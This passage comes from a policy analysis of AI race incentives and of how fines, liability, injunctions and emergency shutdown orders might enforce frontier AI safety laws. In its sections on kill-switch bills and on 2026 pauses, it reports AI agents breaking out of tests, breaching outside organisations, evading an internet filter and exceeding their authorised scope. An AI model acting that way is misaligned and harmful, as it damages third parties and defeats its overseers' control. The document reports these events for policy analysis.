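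The model by Armstrong and colleagues has no regulator, but one is easy to add. Suppose a team that wins with less than full precautions expects to pay a penalty f, measured as a share of the prize. The runner-up then gains only s − L − f by overtaking, so the leader can maintain a safety level of (L + f)/e. The table shows the result for a prize of $500 billion and e = 1. A lead of 1 equals the advantage a team would gain by dropping all its precautions.

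| Leader's lead | Chance that its AI works, without a penalty | Expected penalty needed for full precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 percent | $450 billion |
| 0.5 | 50 percent | $250 billion |
| 0.9 | 90 percent | $50 billion |
| 1 or more | 100 percent | None |

This weakens the argument that a leader will pay the penalty rather than comply. A developer that is far ahead needs little or no penalty, and the hard case is a close race. Much of the penalty's effect also comes from deterring the runner-up, because when the runner-up has less to gain from being careless, the leader can be careful with less risk of losing its lead. A law that applied to the leader but not the runner-up would lose that benefit.

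In the original model, more competitors and more information about capabilities both increase the danger. If capabilities range from 0 to 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. If two teams know nobody's capabilities, not even their own, the chance is 50 percent. Laws that make developers publish what their models can do might therefore intensify a close race, though developers already advertise most of this information.

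The result that a developer far ahead has little reason to hurry depends on the assumption that the more capable team is sure to win. In Gan's contest, a lead only improves the odds. A developer one year ahead of two equal rivals wins about 55 percent of the time, and a month's delay lowers its chance of winning by 1.9 percentage points, slightly more than the same delay would for one of three equal developers. Delay matters little only when the leader is almost certain to win. If the outcome depends heavily on luck, such as which laboratory finds the next important method, even a developer a year ahead has a strong reason to hurry.

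Experimental evidence gives some support for worrying about the runner-up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe development and faster, riskier development. Participants who fell behind turned to the riskier option. This result comes from an exploratory analysis of a simple game, so it is only a hint about how companies behave.

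### Penalties that cost time instead of money

A developer that breaks a rule to save time might care more about losing time than about losing money. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) provides the basic model for testing this idea. In the model, developers need a certain number of rounds to reach a large prize. A careful developer pays for precautions in each round. A careless one pays nothing and moves v times as fast, but with probability r it suffers a setback that wipes out its earnings. Developers gradually copy whichever strategy earns more.

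In a short race, where the prize matters far more than sales along the way, two boundaries follow. Two careless developers finish v times sooner than two careful ones but keep their winnings with probability 1 − r, so carefulness is better for both when r is above 1 − 1/v. The other boundary concerns what a developer chooses when it thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful developer shares the prize with a careful rival and loses to a careless one. A careless developer takes the whole prize from a careful rival and shares it with a careless one, and does either v times sooner. Being careful then pays only when r is above 1 − 1/(3v). For careless developers that are 50 percent faster, the boundaries are 33 and 78 percent:

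| Risk of a ruinous setback | Better for the developers as a group | What developers come to do |
|---|---|---|
| Above 78 percent | Careful development | Careful development |
| 33 to 78 percent | Careful development | Careless development |
| Below 33 percent | Careless development | Careless development |

Rules can help at the intermediate risks in the middle row. Developers take care even without rules when risks are higher, and a rule would hold back development that benefits all of them when risks are lower.

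The model also contains something close to a fine. In each round, a careless developer may be discovered and lose that round's earnings. This works in a long race, where regular earnings matter most, but makes almost no difference in a short one. In the standard example, the prize is worth 100 units for each round of the race, while the developers share sales of only 4 units a round. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) confirmed the weak effect in short races using a later version of the model, and concluded that only the developers' speeds matter in such races, relative to the risk of disaster.

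They therefore tested sanctions that reduce speed. A careful developer that sees a rival behave carelessly slows the rival down in later rounds, but loses some speed itself. It might do this by reporting the misconduct to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to share knowledge. If both developers lose so much speed that neither can progress, careful developers that punish can displace careless ones throughout the middle row. Weaker sanctions help over part of it. If the punisher and the violator each lose 0.75 units of speed, half of the careless developer's speed, the upper boundary falls from 78 to about 67 percent. Sanctions work best when they slow the violator a lot and the punisher only a little, but even inefficient ones help.

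Strong sanctions that place little burden on whoever imposes them also suppress careless development when the risk is low, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. They found that rewards, which speed up careful developers, avoid this problem but usually reduce carelessness less in the middle row. They recommend rewards when nobody yet knows how risky a technology is, and sanctions when the risk is clearly high.

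These conclusions need two adjustments before they apply to frontier AI. In the model, rivals impose the sanctions, whereas under the state laws an attorney general must impose them. The calculation of what is better for the group also includes only the developers' own gains and losses. A catastrophe would mostly harm other people, so the range in which society benefits from careless development must be narrower than the bottom row suggests.

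*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) proposes punishing only developers that pledge to act safely and then break the pledge. In the model, this leads to socially beneficial outcomes throughout the short race. The American state laws also punish a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, but they require it to have one.

### Liability inside a race

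*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) adds liability directly to a model of a race in which two players decide when to deploy a very powerful AI. If the AI turns out to be unsafe, both suffer the same loss. A player that waits does not escape this loss, because its rival will deploy instead. The size of the loss therefore does not affect the choice between leading and following. In the inequality above, A is zero even when the catastrophe would ruin the developer itself.

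Suppose deployment costs $20 billion, the AI has a 90 percent chance of being safe, a failure costs each player $5 trillion, and the loser of the race gets nothing. The leader will deploy if the prize exceeds $22 billion, but when both players' losses are counted, deployment is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds $1.13 trillion. So if the prize is $500 billion, the leader will deploy even though it should wait.

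Tan shows that a private liability of twice the loss to one player, $10 trillion here, would fully correct the leader's incentive, but accepts that nobody could post such a sum. A smaller liability still raises the smallest prize for which the leader would deploy. A $1 trillion liability would raise it from $22 billion to $133 billion, which would deter a leader from deploying for a $100 billion prize but not for a $500 billion one.

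The design of the liability matters as much as its size. Tan proposes that the leader should deposit the money with an independent custodian before deployment and forfeit it for deploying without a safety certificate, whether or not any harm follows. The state would then not have to win a lawsuit years later against a company that might have no money left. Tan's formula, however, assumes that the leader pays only if the AI proves unsafe, a 10 percent chance in this example, so it takes a liability of $4.3 trillion to deter the leader from seeking the $500 billion prize. If the leader instead lost the deposit for any uncertified deployment, as Tan proposes, $430 billion would be enough, though that is still far more than any developer could set aside.

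Tan also identifies a motive that fines on careless companies do not address. A developer may believe that its own AI has a 90 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only an 85 percent chance. If failure would cost it $5 trillion, it will think winning reduces its expected loss by $250 billion. For such a developer, A is negative, and the more it fears a catastrophe, the more it wants to win. Two rivals could each believe this about the other.

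Tan doubts that liability alone can solve the problem, because a leader that expects to lose everything by coming second may rationally forfeit the deposit. The proposed complement is an agreement to share the winner's profits, which reduces B in the inequality instead of raising F. If the two players shared the prize equally, neither would gain anything by deploying first.

Gan compares a limit on research that binds every developer with one that only a single developer observes. In an illustrative scenario without a limit, three racing developers each devote half of their computing power to making AI more capable. They go from automated coding to superhuman research in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common limit, set to maximise the developers' joint interest, would lengthen this to 69 months and reduce the chance to 6 percent. If only one developer observed the limit,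 its rivals would slow down somewhat, and the chance would fall to 57 percent. This is 27 percent of what the common limit would achieve.

The model does not include fines, but it bears on what audits and penalties can achieve if they make developers do more safety work without limiting their speed. If every developer raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 54 percent. The benefit would be larger if developers did not respond by racing faster. With a common limit on speed as well, the chance would be 4 percent. Gan's starting figure of 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and many researchers would choose a much lower one. Starting from 25 percent, the common rule removes 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69.

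### How briefly any developer has led

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score, is the best available measure of how close the race is. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months. The Decoder reported that the lead had changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

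These figures are for individual models, and a company stays in the lead when it replaces its own best model with a better one. Globaia, a website that uses the same index, counts 12 changes in the leading company since GPT-4. That would mean a company leads for a little over three months on average, and even that average includes GPT-4's unusual year. The index also covers only models that Epoch has been able to score, so a company could be further ahead with an unreleased model.

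Leads of a few weeks or months support the argument's premise that the race is close. This is the hard case in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because even a short safety delay can lose a company first place. But the data weaken the premise that losing first place means losing the race, since companies have regained the lead within months and none has yet made its lead permanent. A violation that brings a release forward by six weeks may therefore be worth six weeks of extra sales rather than a tenth of a $500 billion prize.

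That could change if AI systems come to do most AI research, since a small lead might then grow quickly instead of disappearing. Developers' choices depend on whether they expect this, even if they are wrong. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may overestimate the benefit of racing, and that it makes opponents more likely to race too. If developers accepted that argument, they would estimate a lower B, and a given penalty would deter them more.

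### Penalties that come after the prize

Italy's data-protection authority took almost 21 months to fine OpenAI. Models stay at the top of Epoch's index for a median of seven weeks, and at that rate the leader would change about 13 times in that period. A fine imposed that late cannot restore the position lost by a competitor that obeyed the rules.

Payment for breaking the law can come too late to affect competition, as it did in the browser market of the 1990s. American courts found that Microsoft had broken competition law to protect its Windows monopoly from threats that included Netscape's browser. In 2003, Microsoft paid Netscape's owner, AOL Time Warner, $750 million to settle a private claim. By then, Microsoft's browser had more than 90 percent of the market and Netscape had almost disappeared. Netscape might have lost anyway, since Microsoft's browser had improved and came free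 with Windows.

A late penalty can still deter a company that is confident it will come. If Microsoft had known in 1996 what it would pay in 2003, it could have included the sum in its plans. Delay weakens deterrence more when it also makes the penalty less likely. Laws change, new governments settle old cases, and witnesses forget. A company that has won a valuable race can also afford years of appeals, and may have become too important to punish.

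### Governments that need the leader

A leading developer's importance can lower p, the probability of a penalty. The United States had this problem with its largest banks after the financial crisis. Attorney General Eric Holder told a Senate committee in 2013 that the size of some institutions made them difficult to prosecute, because criminal charges could harm the economy. He later insisted that no bank was too big to prosecute. A government that relies on one developer for cyber defence or economic growth could similarly hesitate to penalise it.

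AI developers have already used this kind of power, or at least hinted at it. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic did not give European officials access to its Mythos model.

California sued OpenAI even though the state's budget benefits from AI investment, which suggests that a leader's bargaining power has limits. That power is weaker when several developers have models of similar quality, because a government can turn to another supplier. The short time that developers hold the lead in Epoch's index therefore helps enforcement, even though it makes each developer more anxious about delay. A developer with a lasting lead would find compliance less burdensome but would also be harder to punish.

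### Rivals that the law does not reach

A developer that follows the rules may lose time to rivals that are not bound by them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but that this is difficult beyond a country's borders. Penalties under Californian or European law do not affect a foreign laboratory that neither works nor sells there.

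The size of the problem depends on how far behind those rivals are. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, written for Epoch AI, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, so the figure roughly indicates how far some foreign competitors are behind the American leaders. If it is right, a leading American developer could spend a month on an extra safety test and still be well ahead of those competitors, but it would lose its lead if it spent six.

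The same gap also limits the sales a developer loses by delaying. A foreign developer that wants European customers has to comply with the AI Act, and New York's law applies to frontier models deployed in the state, so a rival cannot legally compete for those customers without coming under the law. It can still compete everywhere else, and for any larger prize from being first in the world. Competition from rivals outside the law is therefore a weak excuse for skipping a test that takes a week, but a much better one for refusing to stop development for a year.

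### Company promises that depend on rivals

Two leading developers have safety policies that take their rivals into account. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

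The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

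Anthropic's change closely matches the prediction of Armstrong and colleagues' model, since the company is more willing to pause when it is well ahead. The policies are good evidence that developers consider their position in the race when deciding whether to delay, but weaker evidence that a penalty would fail, because both policies were voluntary promises and breaking them carried no legal penalty when the companies first made them.

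Clauses that let a developer weaken its safeguards when a rival has weaker ones could also weaken the law. If a framework published under the state acts contains such a clause, a developer that uses it is still complying with its framework, so there is no violation to punish, however large the fine. One careless developer, perhaps one the law doesn't cover, could then release others from their commitments. A legislature could prevent this by setting some minimum safeguards that do not depend on what competitors do.

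### Who else can punish a violator

Customers and investors may also punish a violator. Adding the resulting loss, R, to the fine makes the right-hand side of the inequality p × (F + R) + A. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar calculation for Indian data-protection law. In its illustrative example, a company can save 100 million rupees a year by not complying, but risks a fine of 2.5 billion rupees and a loss of reputation worth 1 billion. The company does better to comply even if the chance of punishment is only 3 percent. This result depends on compliance being cheap. If a developer had $50 billion to gain from breaking the rules and an even chance of punishment, F and R together would have to exceed $100 billion to deter it.

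Investors could impose a loss of that size, since it is 10 percent of the value of a developer worth $1 trillion. Volkswagen's shares lost about a third of their value within two days when its emissions cheating became public. But investors would also share in the $500 billion if the developer won it. If they believe the violation has made that more likely, they may punish the developer less than they punished Volkswagen, which gained no such advantage by cheating.

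Business customers have a more direct interest in safety. In the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), companies that build products on an AI model bear some of the costs when it fails, so the developer can charge more for a safer one. Competition among those companies generally increases investment in safety. Audits and fines increase it further, though they reduce profits and might slow AI adoption. Like the fear of losing customers, the prospect of a higher price mainly encourages developers to prevent faults that customers themselves notice.

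Insurers have an advantage over courts because they charge in advance. If an insurer thinks a developer that needs cover is careless, the developer must pay a higher premium now, not after the race is over. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the state would have to make judgment-proof companies buy this cover. At present, the leading developer can race with very little insurance.

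Employees can slow a developer if its best researchers leave, and lost speed was the kind of loss that mattered most in Han and colleagues' model. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days. This showed how much power the staff had, but they used it to restore their chief executive, not to enforce a safety rule. Tan points to the safety researchers who resigned from OpenAI and other laboratories in 2024 because they thought commercial deadlines were taking priority. Their departures brought publicity but did not visibly slow OpenAI. Staff who own shares also benefit if their company wins, so a mass departure over a skipped safety test seems unlikely unless the test revealed something alarming.

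### Reassuring the developers that comply

A penalty can also affect developers that are never penalised. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, both indicated they would favour slowing down if every competitor did too. Amodei added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". If he is right about his own company and others, some developers race mainly because they expect their rivals to. Punishing one violator could persuade the rest that they can obey the rules without falling behind.

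Han and colleagues' short race gives a rough idea of when a prosecution could make a developer careful by reassuring it about its rival. If a careless developer is again 50 percent faster and faces a 75 percent risk of a ruinous setback, it does better to be careful only when it is more than 60 percent sure that its rival will be careful too. A successful prosecution that raised its confidence from 50 to 70 percent would therefore change its choice, even if the fine was trivial. At a 60 percent risk of a setback, it does better to be careless however sure it is of its rival. Reassurance alone works only when the risk is above about 67 percent. Below that, the developer also has to expect a penalty or some other loss of its own.

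*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines how much developers need to know about each other. In its model, two firms advance a technology that could end both businesses, and each can stop for good at any time. When the risk becomes high compared with the profit from further progress, each firm wants to stop if its rival also stops. If each sees immediately when the other has stopped, both stop by a definite point, because the first to stop knows that its rival will notice and will then have no reason to continue alone.

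This result can fail if firms learn much too late that a rival has stopped. Stopping first is then not worth the risk, and both firms may race until a disaster happens. Every outcome of the model also ends in disaster when each firm thinks its rival is probably a fanatic that will never stop. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster news can make matters worse, because each firm prefers to wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped.

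On this account, enforcement would help most if it quickly gave developers reliable information about one another's conduct. This need not conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information, which concerns rivals' capabilities rather than their compliance. An auditor could confirm that a developer had observed a promised pause without revealing how capable its unreleased models were. The Illinois audits will be annual and produce redacted reports, which is slow in a race where the leading model changes every seven weeks, and a prosecution lasting several years would be slower still. A public finding within weeks that a developer had broken its framework, and had now been made to follow it, could reassure its competitors even if the fine was small.

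## Orders that stop or restrict development instead of charging money

A fine doesn't stop a developer from continuing as before, so it usually takes an order to make the developer follow its own framework within weeks. Depending on the law, an order can halt training, limit computing power or bar a model from a market.

### Why lost time deters differently

Suppose that skipping a series of tests saves a developer one month, and that the state punishes a quarter of such violations. In Gan's contest between three equal developers for a prize of $500 billion, a month was worth about $8 billion. A fine would therefore have to exceed $32 billion to deter the violation, and if the prize doubled, so would the fine required. An order that stopped the developer's work for more than four months would deter the violation whatever the prize, because the developer would be risking time to gain time.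 The legislature would need to know how much time a violation saves and how often the state punishes violators, but not the value of the prize. An order would also deter a start-up that couldn't pay such a large fine.

This reasoning assumes that one month is worth about as much as another and that the order arrives while developers are still racing. It also assumes that the order delays the developer for longer than the violation saved. Most real powers are not designed to do that, and their orders end when the danger or the violation ends. A developer that skips a month of tests and then must spend a month running them loses only the time it gained. If the state catches one violator in four, skipping the tests still saves time on average.

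Emergency powers also differ from punishments because they depend on how dangerous a model is, not on whether its developer broke a rule. Even a careful developer can receive an emergency order if its model turns out to be dangerous. Such orders can prevent harm directly, but a careless developer can avoid them if its model is harmless, so they deter violations only to the extent that careless developers are more likely to receive them.

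### Injunctions, market bans and deletion orders

Courts can already order a developer to stop a specific activity. California's lawsuit against OpenAI asks for an injunction on monitoring and secure testing. The state could seek a preliminary injunction, which takes effect before trial and which California courts grant more readily to public authorities than to private claimants. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the state's Supreme Court held that if a statute provides for an injunction and the government will probably win, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm, and a developer racing its competitors might well argue that it would.

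A judge is more likely to forbid a dangerous kind of test than to halt all training, because the order has to fit the unlawful conduct. Intentionally violating an injunction under California's Unfair Competition Law carries a penalty of up to $6,000 a day, equal to about four seconds of Anthropic's revenue at its May 2026 run rate. Contempt of court is a stronger sanction, because a judge can jail people who refuse to do what an order requires and hold them until they do it. A developer can appeal and ask the court to suspend the order in the meantime. In June 2000 a federal judge ordered the break-up of Microsoft but suspended the order during the appeal, and a year later the appeals court threw it out.

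The European Commission can act without going to court first. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can require the developer of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can require risk reduction only after an official evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The AI Office may begin with a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. A developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but the decision stays in force unless a judge suspends it.

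A developer ordered to withdraw a model loses its European sales, which grow with its business, but can still train a better model elsewhere. If it ignores the order, it faces a fine with the same maximum as for other violations. The Commission has not announced any withdrawal orders.

Italy's dispute with OpenAI is some evidence that orders can work faster than fines. OpenAI changed ChatGPT within about four weeks of the 2023 order, while the fine took almost 21 months and was later overturned in court. But the changes were cheap to make, and Italy was a small part of OpenAI's market.

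The Federal Trade Commission has made companies destroy models. Everalbum, a photo-storage company that the agency accused of misleading users about face recognition, agreed in 2021 to delete the models it had built with their photographs. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' consent. Such settlements are based on how a company obtained its data, so a skipped safety test would not be enough to justify one. A company that refuses to settle can make the agency prove its case, and can appeal if it loses.

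Deleting a frontier model would destroy months of work and perhaps a billion dollars of computing, but if the order arrives years later, the developer may no longer need the model. Everalbum had closed its photo service before the settlement, and said that its newest face-recognition model used no data from the service's users. A frontier model that leads for seven weeks would become obsolete much sooner than Everalbum's older models did.

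### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It was introduced on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover a whole model, or only certain users, uses or means of access. This power would apply to every frontier developer, including a start-up with no revenue.

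The procedure has three steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary determination, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too close for that, the order can come first. It lapses after 45 days at most.
2. The developer has 10 days to apply for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the application. At the hearing the Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
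3. The Secretary can then issue a final order, with a written finding, while the provisional one is still in force. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time.

The developer can ask the Secretary to lift an order at any point, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. A federal court in Washington can review a final order but generally not a provisional one, so a developer might have to stop for 45 days before any judge considered whether the order was justified. The court would apply a deferential test, setting aside a final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, and suing would not suspend the order.

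In Gan's contest, a 45-day delay would cost one of three equal developers about $12 billion. A developer that ignored the order for the same period would owe at most $450 million per violation in daily penalties, so fines alone would not make it obey. The bill therefore adds up to ten years in prison for anyone who wilfully violates an order. It also requires a court to order compliance once the government shows a violation, without the usual proof of irreparable harm.

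Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order suspending a model also covers fine-tuned and merged versions of it, and new models trained in substantial part on its outputs. A developer therefore could not escape the order by making small changes to the model. Covering models trained on its outputs matters because developers often train a new model partly on an older one's outputs.

The largest developers would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation that assesses them continuously and can see unredacted records at any time. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), an organisation that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could still decline to act on the referral. Illinois's annual audit has no comparable link to a power to stop a model.

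### The Kill Switch Act and the testing exception

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. Lieu said the government needed "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models", according to *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*. The House bill would require covered companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. The government could order them to use that ability after an incident.

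| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials |
| Required finding | Imminent catastrophic risk | A covered incident has occurred |
| What the order stops | Development, deployment or internal use | Mainly the running of a model and access to it |
| Duration | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No limit in the bill |
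| Challenge within the department | Application within 10 days; decision within 30 days | Petition within 48 hours; decision within 5 days, with silence counting as refusal |
| Challenge in court | After a final order | Petition within 60 days |

Under the Kill Switch Act, officials can issue an order only after something has gone wrong, but they can often establish that an incident has happened more easily than that a catastrophe is near. The Act also requires a proportionate response, so officials could slow a model down or send its users to an earlier version instead of shutting it off.

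The incident must also occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face attack began during such a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. Broadband Breakfast lists as an open question whether the bill would cover such an incident.

The department could argue that it does. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents that break into another company's computers have left that environment. OpenAI could reply that the attack was still part of "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. It could also argue that the duties concern technology a company makes available to others. The exception sensibly lets developers provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory. Congress could keep that freedom and close the gap by ending the exception as soon as a model affects a system outside the test.

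### New York's limit on computing power

New York's RAISE Act 2.0 could restrict a developer's computing power, StateScoop reported. This is less drastic than a ban. If a developer lost half its computing power, a three-month training run would take about six months, unless the developer gave up sales by moving computers from serving customers to training. Either loss would be larger for a more successful developer.

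A state would find such a limit hard to enforce. A developer can train a model in another state and sell it in New York, so officials would have to check data centres they may have no right to enter. The developer would probably also argue that New York was regulating commerce outside its borders. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on pork from other states. That decision makes the developer's argument harder to win but doesn't settle it for limits on research.

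The bill's other terms are easier to apply. PYMNTS reports that developers would have to submit quarterly reports on research that AI systems carry out. A small lead might grow fastest in this part of development, so the state could learn from the reports when delay was becoming more valuable. Having a senior officer certify the filings would make it harder for executives to say later that they had not known about a problem. Federal law has required chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports since 2002, and those who knowingly certify false ones can go to prison. How much certification deters executives in New York will depend on the personal penalty attached to it.

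### Whether federal law should override the states

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's summary of the bill names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. Laws that do not single out AI developers would still apply, so California could probably continue its case against OpenAI under unfair competition and nuisance law. A state limit on computing power might also be allowed, since it falls outside the three areas.

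The usual argument for overriding state law is that developers operate nationally and should not have to follow fifty sets of rules. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu described the industry's choice as one federal law or fifty state laws, though he would reject a federal law that prevented states from going further. The argument is weaker while the three state laws share one template, but would be stronger if New York adopted RAISE Act 2.0 and other states wrote their own versions.

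The bill's duties are stricter in several ways than those it would replace. Loss of control over a model would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, so the Hugging Face attack would have counted. The duties for large developers would apply to a company that had spent $1 billion on AI and taken in more than $50 million over three years, a much lower revenue threshold than the states use. State attorneys general who opted in could help enforce the penalties.

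The main risk is that states would lose their powers before the federal powers worked. The ban on state rules has no delayed start date, while developers would have a year to publish frameworks and retain auditors. If the federal department were then slow or unwilling to act, nobody would enforce such duties. In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), twenty organisations asked the Senate for binding standards set by the government and a federal minimum that states could exceed.

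Trahan has since moved towards that position, publishing an outline on 19 November that would keep more protective state laws and override only weaker ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. The new version would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors.

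President Trump tried to restrain the states without Congress through a December 2025 executive order, which created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal money. Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety* notes that the order carries less weight than an act of Congress, though the uncertainty may lead states to delay. California has kept SB 53 in force, and New York and Illinois have gone ahead with their laws.

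### Congress after the November elections

Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November 2026, according to Lau and colleagues, and will take control of both chambers in January. A bill generally needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic party. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which would require 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably overcome a filibuster but that overriding a veto would be pretty hard. He sees signs that kill switches and incident reporting might get enough support to survive a veto.

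A shutdown power may therefore have better prospects than a broad regulatory law. House Democrats have elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post, and he wants Congress to pass his bill before the session ends on 3 January.

Senators have been negotiating a draft bill that would let the government block a model before its release, with a right to challenge the decision in federal court, according to a September Reuters report relayed in Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. The draft would also override state laws. Blocking a release protects the public earlier than recalling a model, but it would not stop an accident inside the laboratory.

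Some proposals would restrict every developer at once. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring. Stopping only one company can hand the lead to a domestic rival, and a general pause avoids that. But a general pause also stops developers that have done nothing wrong, and it is much less likely to get past a president who opposes regulation.

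### What slowed developers in 2026

The clearest delays to leading developers in 2026 came from the companies themselves. Several of these delays affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.

| Developer | What it stopped | For how long | Reason or preceding event |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Deployment-focused reinforcement learning for its latest models | Two weeks | The Hugging Face attack |
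| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned frontier training run | Until 28 August | The same attack and the need for stronger controls |
| Anthropic, by the end of August | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the environments | Its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and other work in which its most capable models use tools | Until confident in additional safeguards | An agent evaded an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot |
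| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) and Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) describe the August pauses. Anthropic announced its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Accounts of the September pause differ. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* traced it to the agent that evaded the filter on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that probed US government websites in the summer. Reuters relayed the Wall Street Journal's report on the shelved release.

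A leading developer can therefore withstand some delay. In Gan's contest, losing two weeks would cost one of three equal developers nearly $4 billion, more than a thousand times the largest state fine for one violation. The August pause probably cost OpenAI much less, because the company stopped only part of its work. It restarted the large run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

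No fine is known to have caused any of these decisions, and most formal action came too late to explain the August pauses. OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August. The European Commission sent its first requests for information on 29 August, and California served its subpoena around the end of September and sued in November. The FTC inquiry is an exception, because it was under way before OpenAI disclosed the attack, according to Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026).

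Legal risk may still have contributed. The victim of a second attack could have argued more easily that it was foreseeable, and OpenAI could have breached SB 53 by releasing a model without the safeguards in its framework. Congress was also considering shutdown powers, which gave the company a reason to show that it could stop on its own.

However, OpenAI had other motives that would have been enough to make it stop. Agents that break out of tests threaten their own developer, and California alleges that some gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. Customers would also hesitate to give a model that ignores its limits access to their computers. The public evidence doesn't show how much each motive mattered. California's lawsuit might, if the state obtains internal records of why OpenAI stopped and what its executives feared.

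Since October, most of the new pressure has come from outside the companies. In November the Commission sent its second set of questions, and the non-profits and California sued. None of these steps had forced a developer to stop by early December. Under a voluntary pause, the developer also decides when it is safe to resume, and it has a reason to resume early if it sees a rival catching up. An emergency order would give that decision to someone who is not competing with other developers.

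### Error and political misuse

Officials could stop a model that was safe. Suppose a 45-day suspension costs society $5 billion in lost services, and a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage. The order is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than half a percentage point, but nobody can yet measure such chances that precisely. The FRONTIER Act sets no minimum probability of catastrophe for issuing an order, so one Secretary might act at 1 percent and another only at 30 percent. Section 8, which contains the emergency power, provides no compensation for a developer stopped by mistake.

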